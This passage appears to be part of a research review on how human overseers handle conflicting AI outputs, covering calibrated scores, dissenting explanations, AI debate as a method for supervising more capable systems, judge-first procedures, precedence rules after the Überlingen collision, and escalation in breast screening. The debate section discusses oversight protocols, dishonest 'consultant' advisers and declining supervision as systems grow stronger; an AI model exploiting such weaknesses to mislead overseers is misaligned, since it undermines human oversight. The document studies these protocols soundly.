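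Taudien and colleagues connect this result to "naïve diversification", the habit of spreading weight over the available options. Someone who divides her weight evenly keeps half for her own estimate when she sees one prediction, but a quarter when she sees three. A forecasting experiment with 69 people in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fits this pattern. Participants gave a single source of advice a weight of 0.55 to 0.65. With two sources, they kept about a third of the weight for their own first forecast, as an even division would give. If people divide weight this way, the near-copies that a provider might add to tilt a vote would also increase the panel's overall influence.

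According to a summary of the symposium where Darrah and colleagues presented their work, people heed combined advice from several advisers more than the same kind of advice given separately. This doesn't contradict Taudien and colleagues, because their participants saw the combined prediction in both groups. Perhaps people find a combined figure easiest to use, and trust it more when they can see what went into it.

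The calibrated score would also need careful design. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration alone wasn't enough to bring non-experts' decisions closer to a model's predictions. The correlation between the two increased when the researchers also adjusted the displayed scores using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make choices. Participants didn't report trusting the model more. An adjusted score is no longer calibrated in the ordinary sense, so an officer who took it literally would misjudge the risk. Research on data displays addresses a similar choice between showing information separately and combining it. *Striking a Balance* (2024) is about how aggregating several forecasts affects people's judgment, and *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) is about displays that weight several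 climate forecasts.

Based on the figures from Lu and colleagues, the missing experiment might compare two displays for cases where a high-agreement worker objected to the AI's verdict. One group would see both verdicts, and the other would see only the AI's verdict and a 57% chance that it was right. Showing both verdicts led many people to abandon the AI, although the AI was right more often than not. People who saw the 57% figure instead might have kept following the AI, or they might have taken such a low figure as a reason to go with their own impression.

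The experiment should also include cases where all the models agree and are wrong. In Kohli's test of nine language models, unanimous verdicts were right only about 91% of the time, but an overseer could mistake them for certainty. A calibrated score would show 91%, so it might keep the overseer more alert than unanimity would.

Some participants should know something about the models that the score can't include, such as which one was trained on data from self-employed borrowers. An ideal reader has most to gain from seeing the verdicts separately when they have such knowledge, so an experiment without it would favour the score. Another group could see both the score and the verdicts, which many banks would probably choose to show.

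Researchers would have to report responses to right and wrong advice separately, and they would need more people than the panel study had. If participants varied as much as Tsuchiya and Baba's did, a study would need about 190 people per group, each judging 50 cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. That is about six times the size of Tsuchiya and Baba's groups. Recruiting that many people is feasible for an online experiment, but would be much harder if they had to be loan officers.

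## Whether showing the reasons behind a disagreement helps

Suppose one model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 60% and another puts it at 40%. The loan officer knows that at least one of them is off, but she can't tell from the scores which one it is or what to check. Now suppose her screen also shows that the first model marked the applicant down for two months without a salary, while the second gave more weight to his ten years with the same employer. She can look at his bank statements, and if she finds that his employer just paid him late, she has grounds to discount the first score.

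### Reasons that people can check

An objection given without a reason mostly changes how suspicious an overseer is of the advice in general. A reason could also help her tell right advice from wrong, because it points to a fact she can check against the file. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, distinguish explanations that prove an answer, such as a path drawn through a maze, from those that only support it. Most explanations of AI predictions are the second kind. For example, a list of the facts that counted most towards a refusal doesn't show that the refusal is right. Reingold and colleagues compare the overseer to a judge in court, who ought to hear both sides.

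Explanations of a single model's advice have a mixed record. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's decisions, but adding explanations to the predictions brought no further improvement. They also cite an experiment in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors. However, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistencies within an explanation, which a reader can spot without knowing the right answer, made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

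People can also find reasons appealing whether or not they lead to accurate advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people advice from three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40% of the time they picked the one that argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. That was about 10 percentage points more than for the adviser that shared only the decision, and 8 more than for the one that shared both. The preference weakened when people considered giving the advisers new tasks. These dilemmas have no right answers, so the study can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, but a loan officer might similarly prefer the model that gives the reasons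 she would have given.

### A second model that argues the other side

Reingold and colleagues define a dissenting explanation as the explanation for a second model's opposite prediction. They tested these explanations on reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half written by crowd workers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. People can tell the two apart with at most 62% accuracy. The main model, a simple linear one, was right 87% of the time, and the second, a small neural network trained on the same data, was right 79% of the time. The explanations were highlighted words that had pushed a model towards its prediction.

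The two models disagreed on 32 reviews, about 10% of those set aside for testing. The researchers took all 20 reviews for the experiment from these 32. The main model was wrong on 8 of those 20, and because each review had only two possible answers, the second model was right on exactly those 8. Since the models disagreed on every review participants saw, the disagreement itself couldn't help them pick out the errors, and they had to rely on the highlighted words or their own reading.

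Each of the 178 participants saw one of four displays: the main model's prediction alone; that prediction with the words supporting it; both models' predictions, each with its supporting words; or the main model's prediction with its supporting words for each answer.

Participants over-relied significantly less when they saw the dissenting explanation than when they saw a single explanation, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly. Contrary to what the researchers expected, adding an explanation to the main model's prediction had not raised over-reliance. Over-reliance was also higher when one model explained both answers than when the explanations came from two models, so the extra material on the screen can't explain the whole effect.

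#### What unchanged accuracy means

Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had merely rejected more correct advice, their accuracy would have dropped. This test is weak when the AI is right only 60% of the time. If the dissent made people 15 points less likely to follow any prediction, their accuracy would gain 0.4 × 15 = 6 points from the wrong predictions and lose 0.6 × 15 = 9 points from the right ones, a net loss of only 3 points. An experiment with about 45 people in each group and 20 reviews per person would usually miss a drop of that size. Even if accuracy stayed the same, people must have rejected more correct advice, by 10 points for every 15-point fall in over-reliance.

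A later comparison in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Reingold and colleagues had 45 more people judge the same reviews without AI. These people were right 61% of the time. Their agreement with the main model's predictions, which they did not see, was 0.115 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.34 for people who saw one explanation, but for those who also saw the dissent it was about the same as for people without AI. On 19 of the 20 reviews, the people who saw the dissent gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people without AI.

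The dissent seems to have cancelled the AI's influence and left people with their own judgment. That didn't reduce accuracy here, because the main model did no better on these 20 reviews than people did alone. But if a bank's main model were right in 80% of its disagreements with a second model, an officer who relied on her own judgment and was right 61% of the time would make many more mistakes than one who followed the main model.

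The experiment also can't show that the reasons mattered. No group saw the second model's verdict without its highlighted words, so the verdict alone might have had the same effect. Mishra and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adding explanations to a bare disagreement can raise over-reliance, but it can't support that claim without such a group.

#### Making a model disagree

Two ordinary models may agree on most cases, so Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to train a second model to disagree more often. One method rewards it for contradicting the first model. Another gives extra weight to the examples the first model got wrong. In their tests, the strongest version of the weighting method raised disagreement from 8.7% to 14.9% of reviews, while the second model's accuracy fell from about 86% to 83%.

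The objections became less reliable as they became more common. The paper's percentages imply that the number of objections rose from about 28 to 48 in 320 reviews, and the number of correct ones from about 11 to 15, so the share that were correct fell from 39% to 32%. The new model caught a few more of the first one's errors, but it also raised about four extra wrong objections for each extra correct one.

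They could also create a dissenting model on demand by retraining a network on a single review until it changed its verdict. This reversed roughly 80% of the predictions within 20 steps, while the network's overall accuracy stayed near 88%. If a bank did this for every applicant, the officer would always have an argument against the main model. She could then learn nothing about the applicant from the fact that a model objected, so showing her the disagreement would help only if the argument itself was useful. The retrained networks also gave weight to largely the same words as before, so the argument might add little to the first model's own list of pros and cons.

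### Separate verdicts on used cars

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes closer to separating verdicts from reasons, because it varied the two independently. For each used-car listing, the researchers made three requests to one language model, GPT-5.1. The first included the photographs and the asking price, the second included the technical specifications and the price, and the third included everything. Each request produced a verdict and a short explanation. Three independent car experts provided the right answers.

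All 240 participants saw the overall verdict. Half also saw the other two verdicts, and half of each group saw explanations as well. Everyone judged 16 cars and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each. They received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy.

Across the displays with and without explanations, separate verdicts raised how often people followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered how often they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right advice, raising it from 69.9% to 74.6%. They lowered how often people overrode wrong advice only slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance. The table gives the results for each display, with discernment calculated from the published counts.

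| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discernment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 12 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 8 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 12 points | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 65% | 13 points | 66.9% |

Every group scored below the AI's 75%. Discernment was lowest when people saw separate verdicts without reasons, as one would expect if reasons help and verdicts alone don't. But each group saw only 240 wrong recommendations in total, so a 5-point difference in discernment could easily be due to chance. The researchers predicted that explanations would make separate verdicts more useful, but their test didn't confirm this. The effect of explanations on accuracy, nearly 3 points, met their threshold for significance, while the effect of separate verdicts,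 about 2 points, fell just short.

#### When the photographs and the specifications agreed

Showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed. For those cars, people who saw the verdicts followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, but caught only 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, people followed correct advice about 69% of the time and caught about 46% of wrong advice, whether or not they could see the conflict.

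Mishra and colleagues conclude that people treat agreement as proof and leave disagreement unused. The first claim is well supported. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right on exactly 75% of them, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave people no reason to trust the overall verdict more, but it still persuaded them. The two verdicts also came from the same model, so they probably shared some of its mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated such dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

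The same selection undermines the second half. If the AI is right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts conflict, disagreement doesn't indicate an error, and an ideal reader would ignore it. Mishra and colleagues reply that people caught more of the AI's errors when the verdicts conflicted (46.5% against 31.2%), which suggests to them that the conflict contained useful information. But people who couldn't see the conflict also caught more errors on those cars, so the cars themselves may have made the errors easier to notice. The comparison also rests on only eight wrongly judged cars of each kind, and the difference isn't statistically significant when analyzed by car.

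Participants had no way to find any of this out, because they received no feedback on their answers. Outside the experiment, agreement between sources often does indicate that a case is easy, so it was natural to assume the same here. It is odder that people became more trusting when the verdicts agreed but not less trusting when they conflicted, since anyone who treats agreement as a reason for trust should trust less without it. One possible explanation is that the richer display raised trust in general and conflict lowered it back to where it began. Another is that the overall verdict always sided with one of the two separate ones, so a conflict may have looked like two votes against one.

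The experiment therefore can't show whether people would use a disagreement that did predict errors. To test this, researchers could choose cars on which the AI was right 90% of the time when the sources agreed and 60% of the time when they didn't, and give people feedback so they could learn the pattern. They would also have to measure how well people do alone, which this study didn't, because someone who is right only 55% of the time without help should still follow the AI's advice even when the sources disagree.

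#### Three proposals for the display

Mishra and colleagues suggest three changes for designers to test. A system could show the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would avoid the persuasive effect of agreement. It could state what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. Or it could explain the conflict instead of giving each source's case separately.

The first change would involve a trade-off. On the cars where the sources agreed, showing the agreement led people to follow more right advice, which added about 7 right decisions per hundred, but also to catch fewer errors, which removed about 3. Hiding the agreement would therefore reduce accuracy in a case like this one, and would be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than about twice as harmful as rejecting right advice. People might also learn that a screen without separate verdicts means the sources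 agree.

An organization can say what a conflict means only if it has records of how often the advice was wrong when the sources conflicted. A bank with such records could tell its officer that the recommendation is right in six out of ten cases like this one, which is equivalent to giving a calibrated score.

The third proposal is closest to the loan example. The experiment never explained conflicts, and the researchers barred the overall explanation from mentioning them. A participant might have learned separately that the bodywork looked clean and that the mileage was high. With an explanation of the conflict, a buyer could have learned that the price was based on the car being in better condition than its mileage suggests, and then checked the photographs for signs of wear.

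### Two models that argue opposite answers

Debate deliberately shows the overseer a disagreement between models. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, each trying to convince a judge, who chooses between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't have answered the question alone can still recognise the better case.

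*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence. Debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that they had read and the judges had not. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously and could see both sides' earlier arguments. The judge then picked one of two answers. In one version, the judge could also comment or ask questions between rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text.

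The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A debater defending a false answer faces an equally persuasive opponent, while a consultant faces no opponent.

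One advantage of this design over the hotel and used-car studies is that a judge can't gain accuracy just by following the AI more or less. One debater is always right and the other always wrong, so any improvement has to come from telling the right argument from the wrong one.

#### Judges who start with strong beliefs

Judges had no opinion on the story questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges were Americans, recruited so that half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The judges could question the AI, which had reference sources to cite.

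Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The gap between the two methods was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points (which could be chance) for sceptics. Mainstream judges gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates.

In the paper, judges ended up siding with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. In the debates, they sided with the right debater 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time, a difference of 40 points. Their first answers in the debate sessions, before any help, correspond to a difference of 26 points. Debate therefore improved discernment, while judges who heard only one side were slightly worse at telling right from wrong than they had been without help.

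Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

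Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The improvement was significant, but the debate group had started lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and in groups that size the 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group's final accuracy was also not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Other participants, who read debates and then discussed them with people or AI models, improved by 11 and 4 points respectively, though neither result was significant by itself.

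As with the COVID-19 claims, judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, just over a quarter of the total, were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis.

### When debate doesn't beat simpler help

Debate has worked best where the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues review earlier studies in which short debates failed to help judges who couldn't see the full text. In other studies they review, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In one recent study, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer. In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, one AI judge improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but most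 showed no significant change.

A loan officer and two credit models may well use the same file. If so, the models can't give her a fact she lacks, though they might draw her attention to one she has overlooked. She may also have information the models lack, for instance from an interview.

The comparison with consultancy also flatters debate as a tool for everyday oversight. A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a fair test of whether judges can resist a dishonest adviser, but a bank wouldn't buy a model that was right only half the time. If the COVID-19 judges had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right in a share *a* of cases, their accuracy would have been:

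**accuracy = 0.84 × *a* + 0.37 × (1 − *a*)**

By this estimate, people would have matched the 70% accuracy they had with debate if their adviser had been right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right about 79% of the time. An ordinary recommendation could have helped them more than a debate, because a debate gives both answers equal space and hides which one the AI rated as more likely. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate adviser the same way, and that a better model would not produce better debates.

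None of these three studies compared debate with telling people which answer the AI favours and how sure it is. That comparison would be the relevant test for a bank choosing between a debate and a calibrated score. The comparison with consultancy is more appropriate when the supervisor can't trust the AI to give its honest opinion, which is the situation debate was designed for.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues that tested four supervision methods as games. Debate was the most successful, but all four became less successful as the supervised system became stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI developer has been documented using protocols of this kind in production.

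### Better judgment or more and less trust

The three ways of showing reasons affected people differently. Dissenting explanations made them follow the AI less, while the separate verdicts and explanations about used cars made them follow it more. There is no good evidence that either made people better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Debate improved people's ability to tell correct from incorrect, at least in the COVID-19 study, but it is the only one of the three in which following the AI more often couldn't have raised accuracy by itself.

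Some of the difference may come from how easily people could check the reasons. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could rely on verified quotations and had the highest accuracy. The COVID-19 debaters cited sources. Readers of hotel reviews saw highlighted words, and one participant said these weren't the words that helped tell real reviews from fake ones. The studies also differed in many other ways, including how hard the questions were and how much the judges knew, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it gives a bank a reason to prefer explanations that refer to something in the file, such as a missing salary payment on a given date, over a list of weighted factors.

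A display could also show both that models disagree and why. Disagreement can indicate that a case is hard if the models weren't assigned opposing sides, as they are in a staged debate, where they disagree about every case. The models' reasons might then help the officer decide which one to believe. None of these experiments tested this combination on cases where disagreement predicted errors.

Checking reasons takes time that many overseers don't have. The COVID-19 sessions lasted about 11 minutes per claim, and an officer with four minutes per file couldn't hold a debate about each one. If she only glances at the two arguments, she may follow whichever is longer. Similarly, a few participants in the hotel experiment said they chose the paragraph with more highlighted words.

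## Procedures for acting on conflicting outputs

When two models score a loan application differently, the loan officer still has to act on it. She can ignore the difference if both scores fall on the same side of the bank's threshold. If one model recommends approval and the other refusal, and she has no instructions for handling the conflict, she may pick the recommendation that fits her first impression.

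The bank can decide in advance what should happen when outputs conflict. It can have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees any verdict, rank the sources so that one always overrides the others, send the file to another reviewer, or hold the decision until more information is available.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Under this procedure, the officer reads the file and records an answer before seeing the models' recommendations. If two equally accurate, independent models conflict, their recommendations cancel out, and her own view is the only evidence left. Her view counts as separate evidence only if she formed it without seeing their recommendations.

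The bank also has to ask the reviewer for a first answer on some files where the models agree. If the software asked only when they disagreed, the request would reveal the disagreement to her.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the X-ray, and the other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The AI's estimates were averages from eight neural networks, so the radiologists couldn't see whether the networks disagreed.

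Judging first made the radiologists a little less likely to go along with the AI. They reported 65% of the findings it flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. On the findings experts agree about most easily, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). If these small differences are real, judging first improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings.

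In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Most of their answers were therefore the same as they would have been without the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. Both groups spent about three minutes per image, perhaps because the radiologists who had already answered only glanced at the AI's results. These radiologists also found the AI useful for fewer images (17%, against 36% for the other group), but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

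*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, and least accurate without AI. Those who saw the advice after their diagnosis were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw it at the start. The researchers had physicians think aloud, and attribute the gain to closer reading of the clinical information and the AI's reasons.

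A randomised trial with 70 American physicians found no such advantage. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave them written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, while those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. That difference could also be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

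Unlike the radiologists, these physicians used the second opinion. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. The display may be one reason. The AI compared its assessment with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised both. The physician then had to choose whether to keep or revise each answer, whereas the radiologists could move on to the next dog without making that choice.

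The difficulty of the case may also matter. *The Devil's Advocate* reports an experiment in which 30 rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Judging first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make decisions worse in difficult ones, where the doctors resisted an AI that contradicted them. This is a concern for a bank because the files on which models disagree tend to be difficult.

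*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three measures of this general type failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also reports that such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. People who record a first answer may still move toward the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their initial assessment to the AI's, and gave the AI more weight under time pressure.

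The procedure can lead people to ignore good advice as well as resist bad advice, and the studies differ on which is more common. The procedure still gives the bank a record of what the officer thought before anyone influenced her, which the bank would otherwise have to collect separately.

#### When the model sees the first answer

A language model's answer may also be influenced by the physician's if the model sees it first. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. Even so, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the model answered first. Such a list partly reflects the physician's own opinion, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

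In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 published medical cases, sometimes with a clinician's reasoning attached. Reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it, and GPT-4o nearly 30 points less likely. Good reasoning raised the rate by 20.4 points, though some of that gain came from models repeating what the clinician had written. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it.

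A bank can avoid the problem by running its models on the file alone and storing the results before giving the models the officer's answer. A conventional credit model has a fixed list of inputs that doesn't include her answer.

### A fixed order of precedence

An order of precedence establishes in advance which source to follow when sources conflict. The institution writes the rule, and the person on the spot can apply it in almost no time, so it is most useful when there are only seconds to act.

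On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger plane were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each plane carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last fifty seconds before the planes collided in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

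| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend" | Crew begins to descend; TCAS: "climb" |
| 21:34:58 | Crew begins to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
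| 21:35:19 | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; crew keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet | The planes collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two planes died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the conflict between TCAS and the controller. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, but then the controller repeated his instruction to descend. The crew never told him about the TCAS advisory (FlightGlobal, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*).

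The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either source would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on an aviation blog, reports that the investigators concluded the planes would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to descend, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it at the moment of the crash.

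The crews had no consistent rule to apply. The BFU described the regulations on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) explains that American rules told pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, but international rules did not cover such conflicts. A pilots' manual called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably conclude that the controller took priority. Seventeen months before the accident, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had come within about 35 feet of each other after a similar conflict.

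In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, MiGFlug reports. The BFU and the Japanese investigators had both asked for this. A forum thread, *Investigation Report May 2004*, quotes the BFU's reasoning that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other plane, and that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. By that reasoning, crews should act at once and then tell the controller.

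People don't always follow a clear rule. In June 2011 two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had begun to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to an incident report that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

A bank has less reason to use a rule that always gives one model precedence. If it always follows its first credit model, the second never changes a decision and the bank might as well switch it off. Precedence can still make sense if it depends on the type of case. For example, the bank could follow the model with better data on self-employed people when an applicant is self-employed.

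The bank could also give priority to one verdict instead of one model, and refuse an applicant only when both models recommend refusal. Suppose the two models make independent errors and each misjudges 20% of good applicants and 20% of bad ones. The rule would cut wrong refusals from 20% of good applicants to 4%, but raise wrong approvals from 20% of bad applicants to 36%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the bank weighs a wrong refusal against a loan default. Under the AI Act the officer must still be able to depart from the result, so the rule can only be a starting point for her decision.

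### Escalation to another reviewer

Escalation means sending a file with conflicting outputs to someone else, usually a more senior person, who decides. It takes that person's time and makes the applicant wait. Escalation should probably be automatic, since people seldom ask for help. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of the participants who could request a second opinion ever did, and the veterinary radiologists wanted a colleague's view on about 1% of findings. Those who had judged first also seemed less inclined to ask when they disagreed with the AI, so having people judge first may make them less likely to escalate.

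Suppose a bank has three models, each right in 80% of cases, with independent errors. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%, and they split in the remaining 48%. Exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% of cases, so the majority is wrong in 9.6% + 0.8% = 10.4%. If a reviewer sees every split and always decides it correctly, the only errors left are the 0.8% of cases where all three models are wrong.

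Now suppose that in 30% of cases something, such as a gap in the models' shared records, makes all three give the same verdict. That verdict is still right 80% of the time, and the models are independent as before in the other 70% of cases, so each model's accuracy is unchanged.

| Per 100 cases | Independent models | Shared verdict in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models split | 48.0 | 33.6 |
| Majority wrong | 10.4 | 13.3 |
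| Majority wrong in a split | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| All three wrong | 0.8 | 6.6 |

The number of cases where the models disagree falls from 48 to 0.7 × 48 = 33.6. All three models are now wrong in 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 6.6 cases, and no reviewer sees any of them. This could look like progress to a manager, because the models disagree less often and the reviewer has 30% less work.

A real reviewer also makes mistakes. The majority is right in 80% of splits in both columns, so a reviewer who is right less often than that does worse than an automatic majority vote. With independent models, a reviewer who gets 90% of splits right cuts total errors from 10.4 to 5.6, while one who gets 70% right raises them to 15.2. Splits in practice are often the hard cases, so the bank should measure the reviewer's accuracy on splits, not on ordinary files.

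Reviewing only the cases where the models split therefore works well if the models rarely share errors. To find out whether they do, the bank has to check some unanimous cases too. In the example, about 1.5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong if the models are independent, and 9.9% if they sometimes share a verdict. If the bank checks 100 unanimous cases at random, it will find at least five errors about 97% of the time if the models sometimes share a verdict, but about 2% of the time if they are independent. Checking one unanimous case in twenty would add about three cases per hundred to the reviewer's load.

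The checker shouldn't know that the models agreed, because unanimous advice sways people even when it is wrong. The checker also needs something the models didn't have, or they may repeat the models' mistake and record it as correct.

Escalating every split can be expensive. In Kohli's record of nine language models it would have sent 681 of 1,000 items to a person.

### Double reading in breast screening

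Breast screening uses escalation on a large scale. In the British programme, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres send a case to arbitration if the readers disagree, while others send every recall, even when both readers want it. Germany also uses two independent radiologists, with a consensus conference or arbitration where necessary, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is similar but simpler, with no arbitrator.

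Breast screening programmes that are short of radiologists would like an AI to do one of the two readings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI from Google in the past records of 45,602 women at two London centres. They then had 22 readers, working in pairs, carry out the resulting arbitrations. The records covered the 39 months after screening, so they also included cancers that appeared at or before the next screening.

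After arbitration, the results with the AI were about the same as with two people. The cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 with two people, and the recall rates were 3.9% and 4.2%. Neither difference was significant. With the AI, people made 46% fewer initial readings, counting those for women whose images the AI couldn't process.

However, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated all recalls. The researchers estimate that total reading time still fell by about 40%, counting each arbitration as five ordinary readings. A larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimates a 32% saving in reader time and 60% more arbitrations. If arbitrators are scarcer than ordinary readers, a programme could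 save time overall and still have a longer queue for arbitration.

#### What the arbitrators rejected

Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that were diagnosed only later, roughly twice the share flagged by two human readers. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, 80 of whom were diagnosed only after that round of screening.

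The published rates imply that arbitration with the AI spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall and missed about 117 cancers that at least one reader had flagged, or about 33 women spared for each cancer missed. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue where the AI points has a good reason to reject its flag, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere. But in another 24 cases the AI had marked only the tumour. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the AI might have persuaded the arbitrators.

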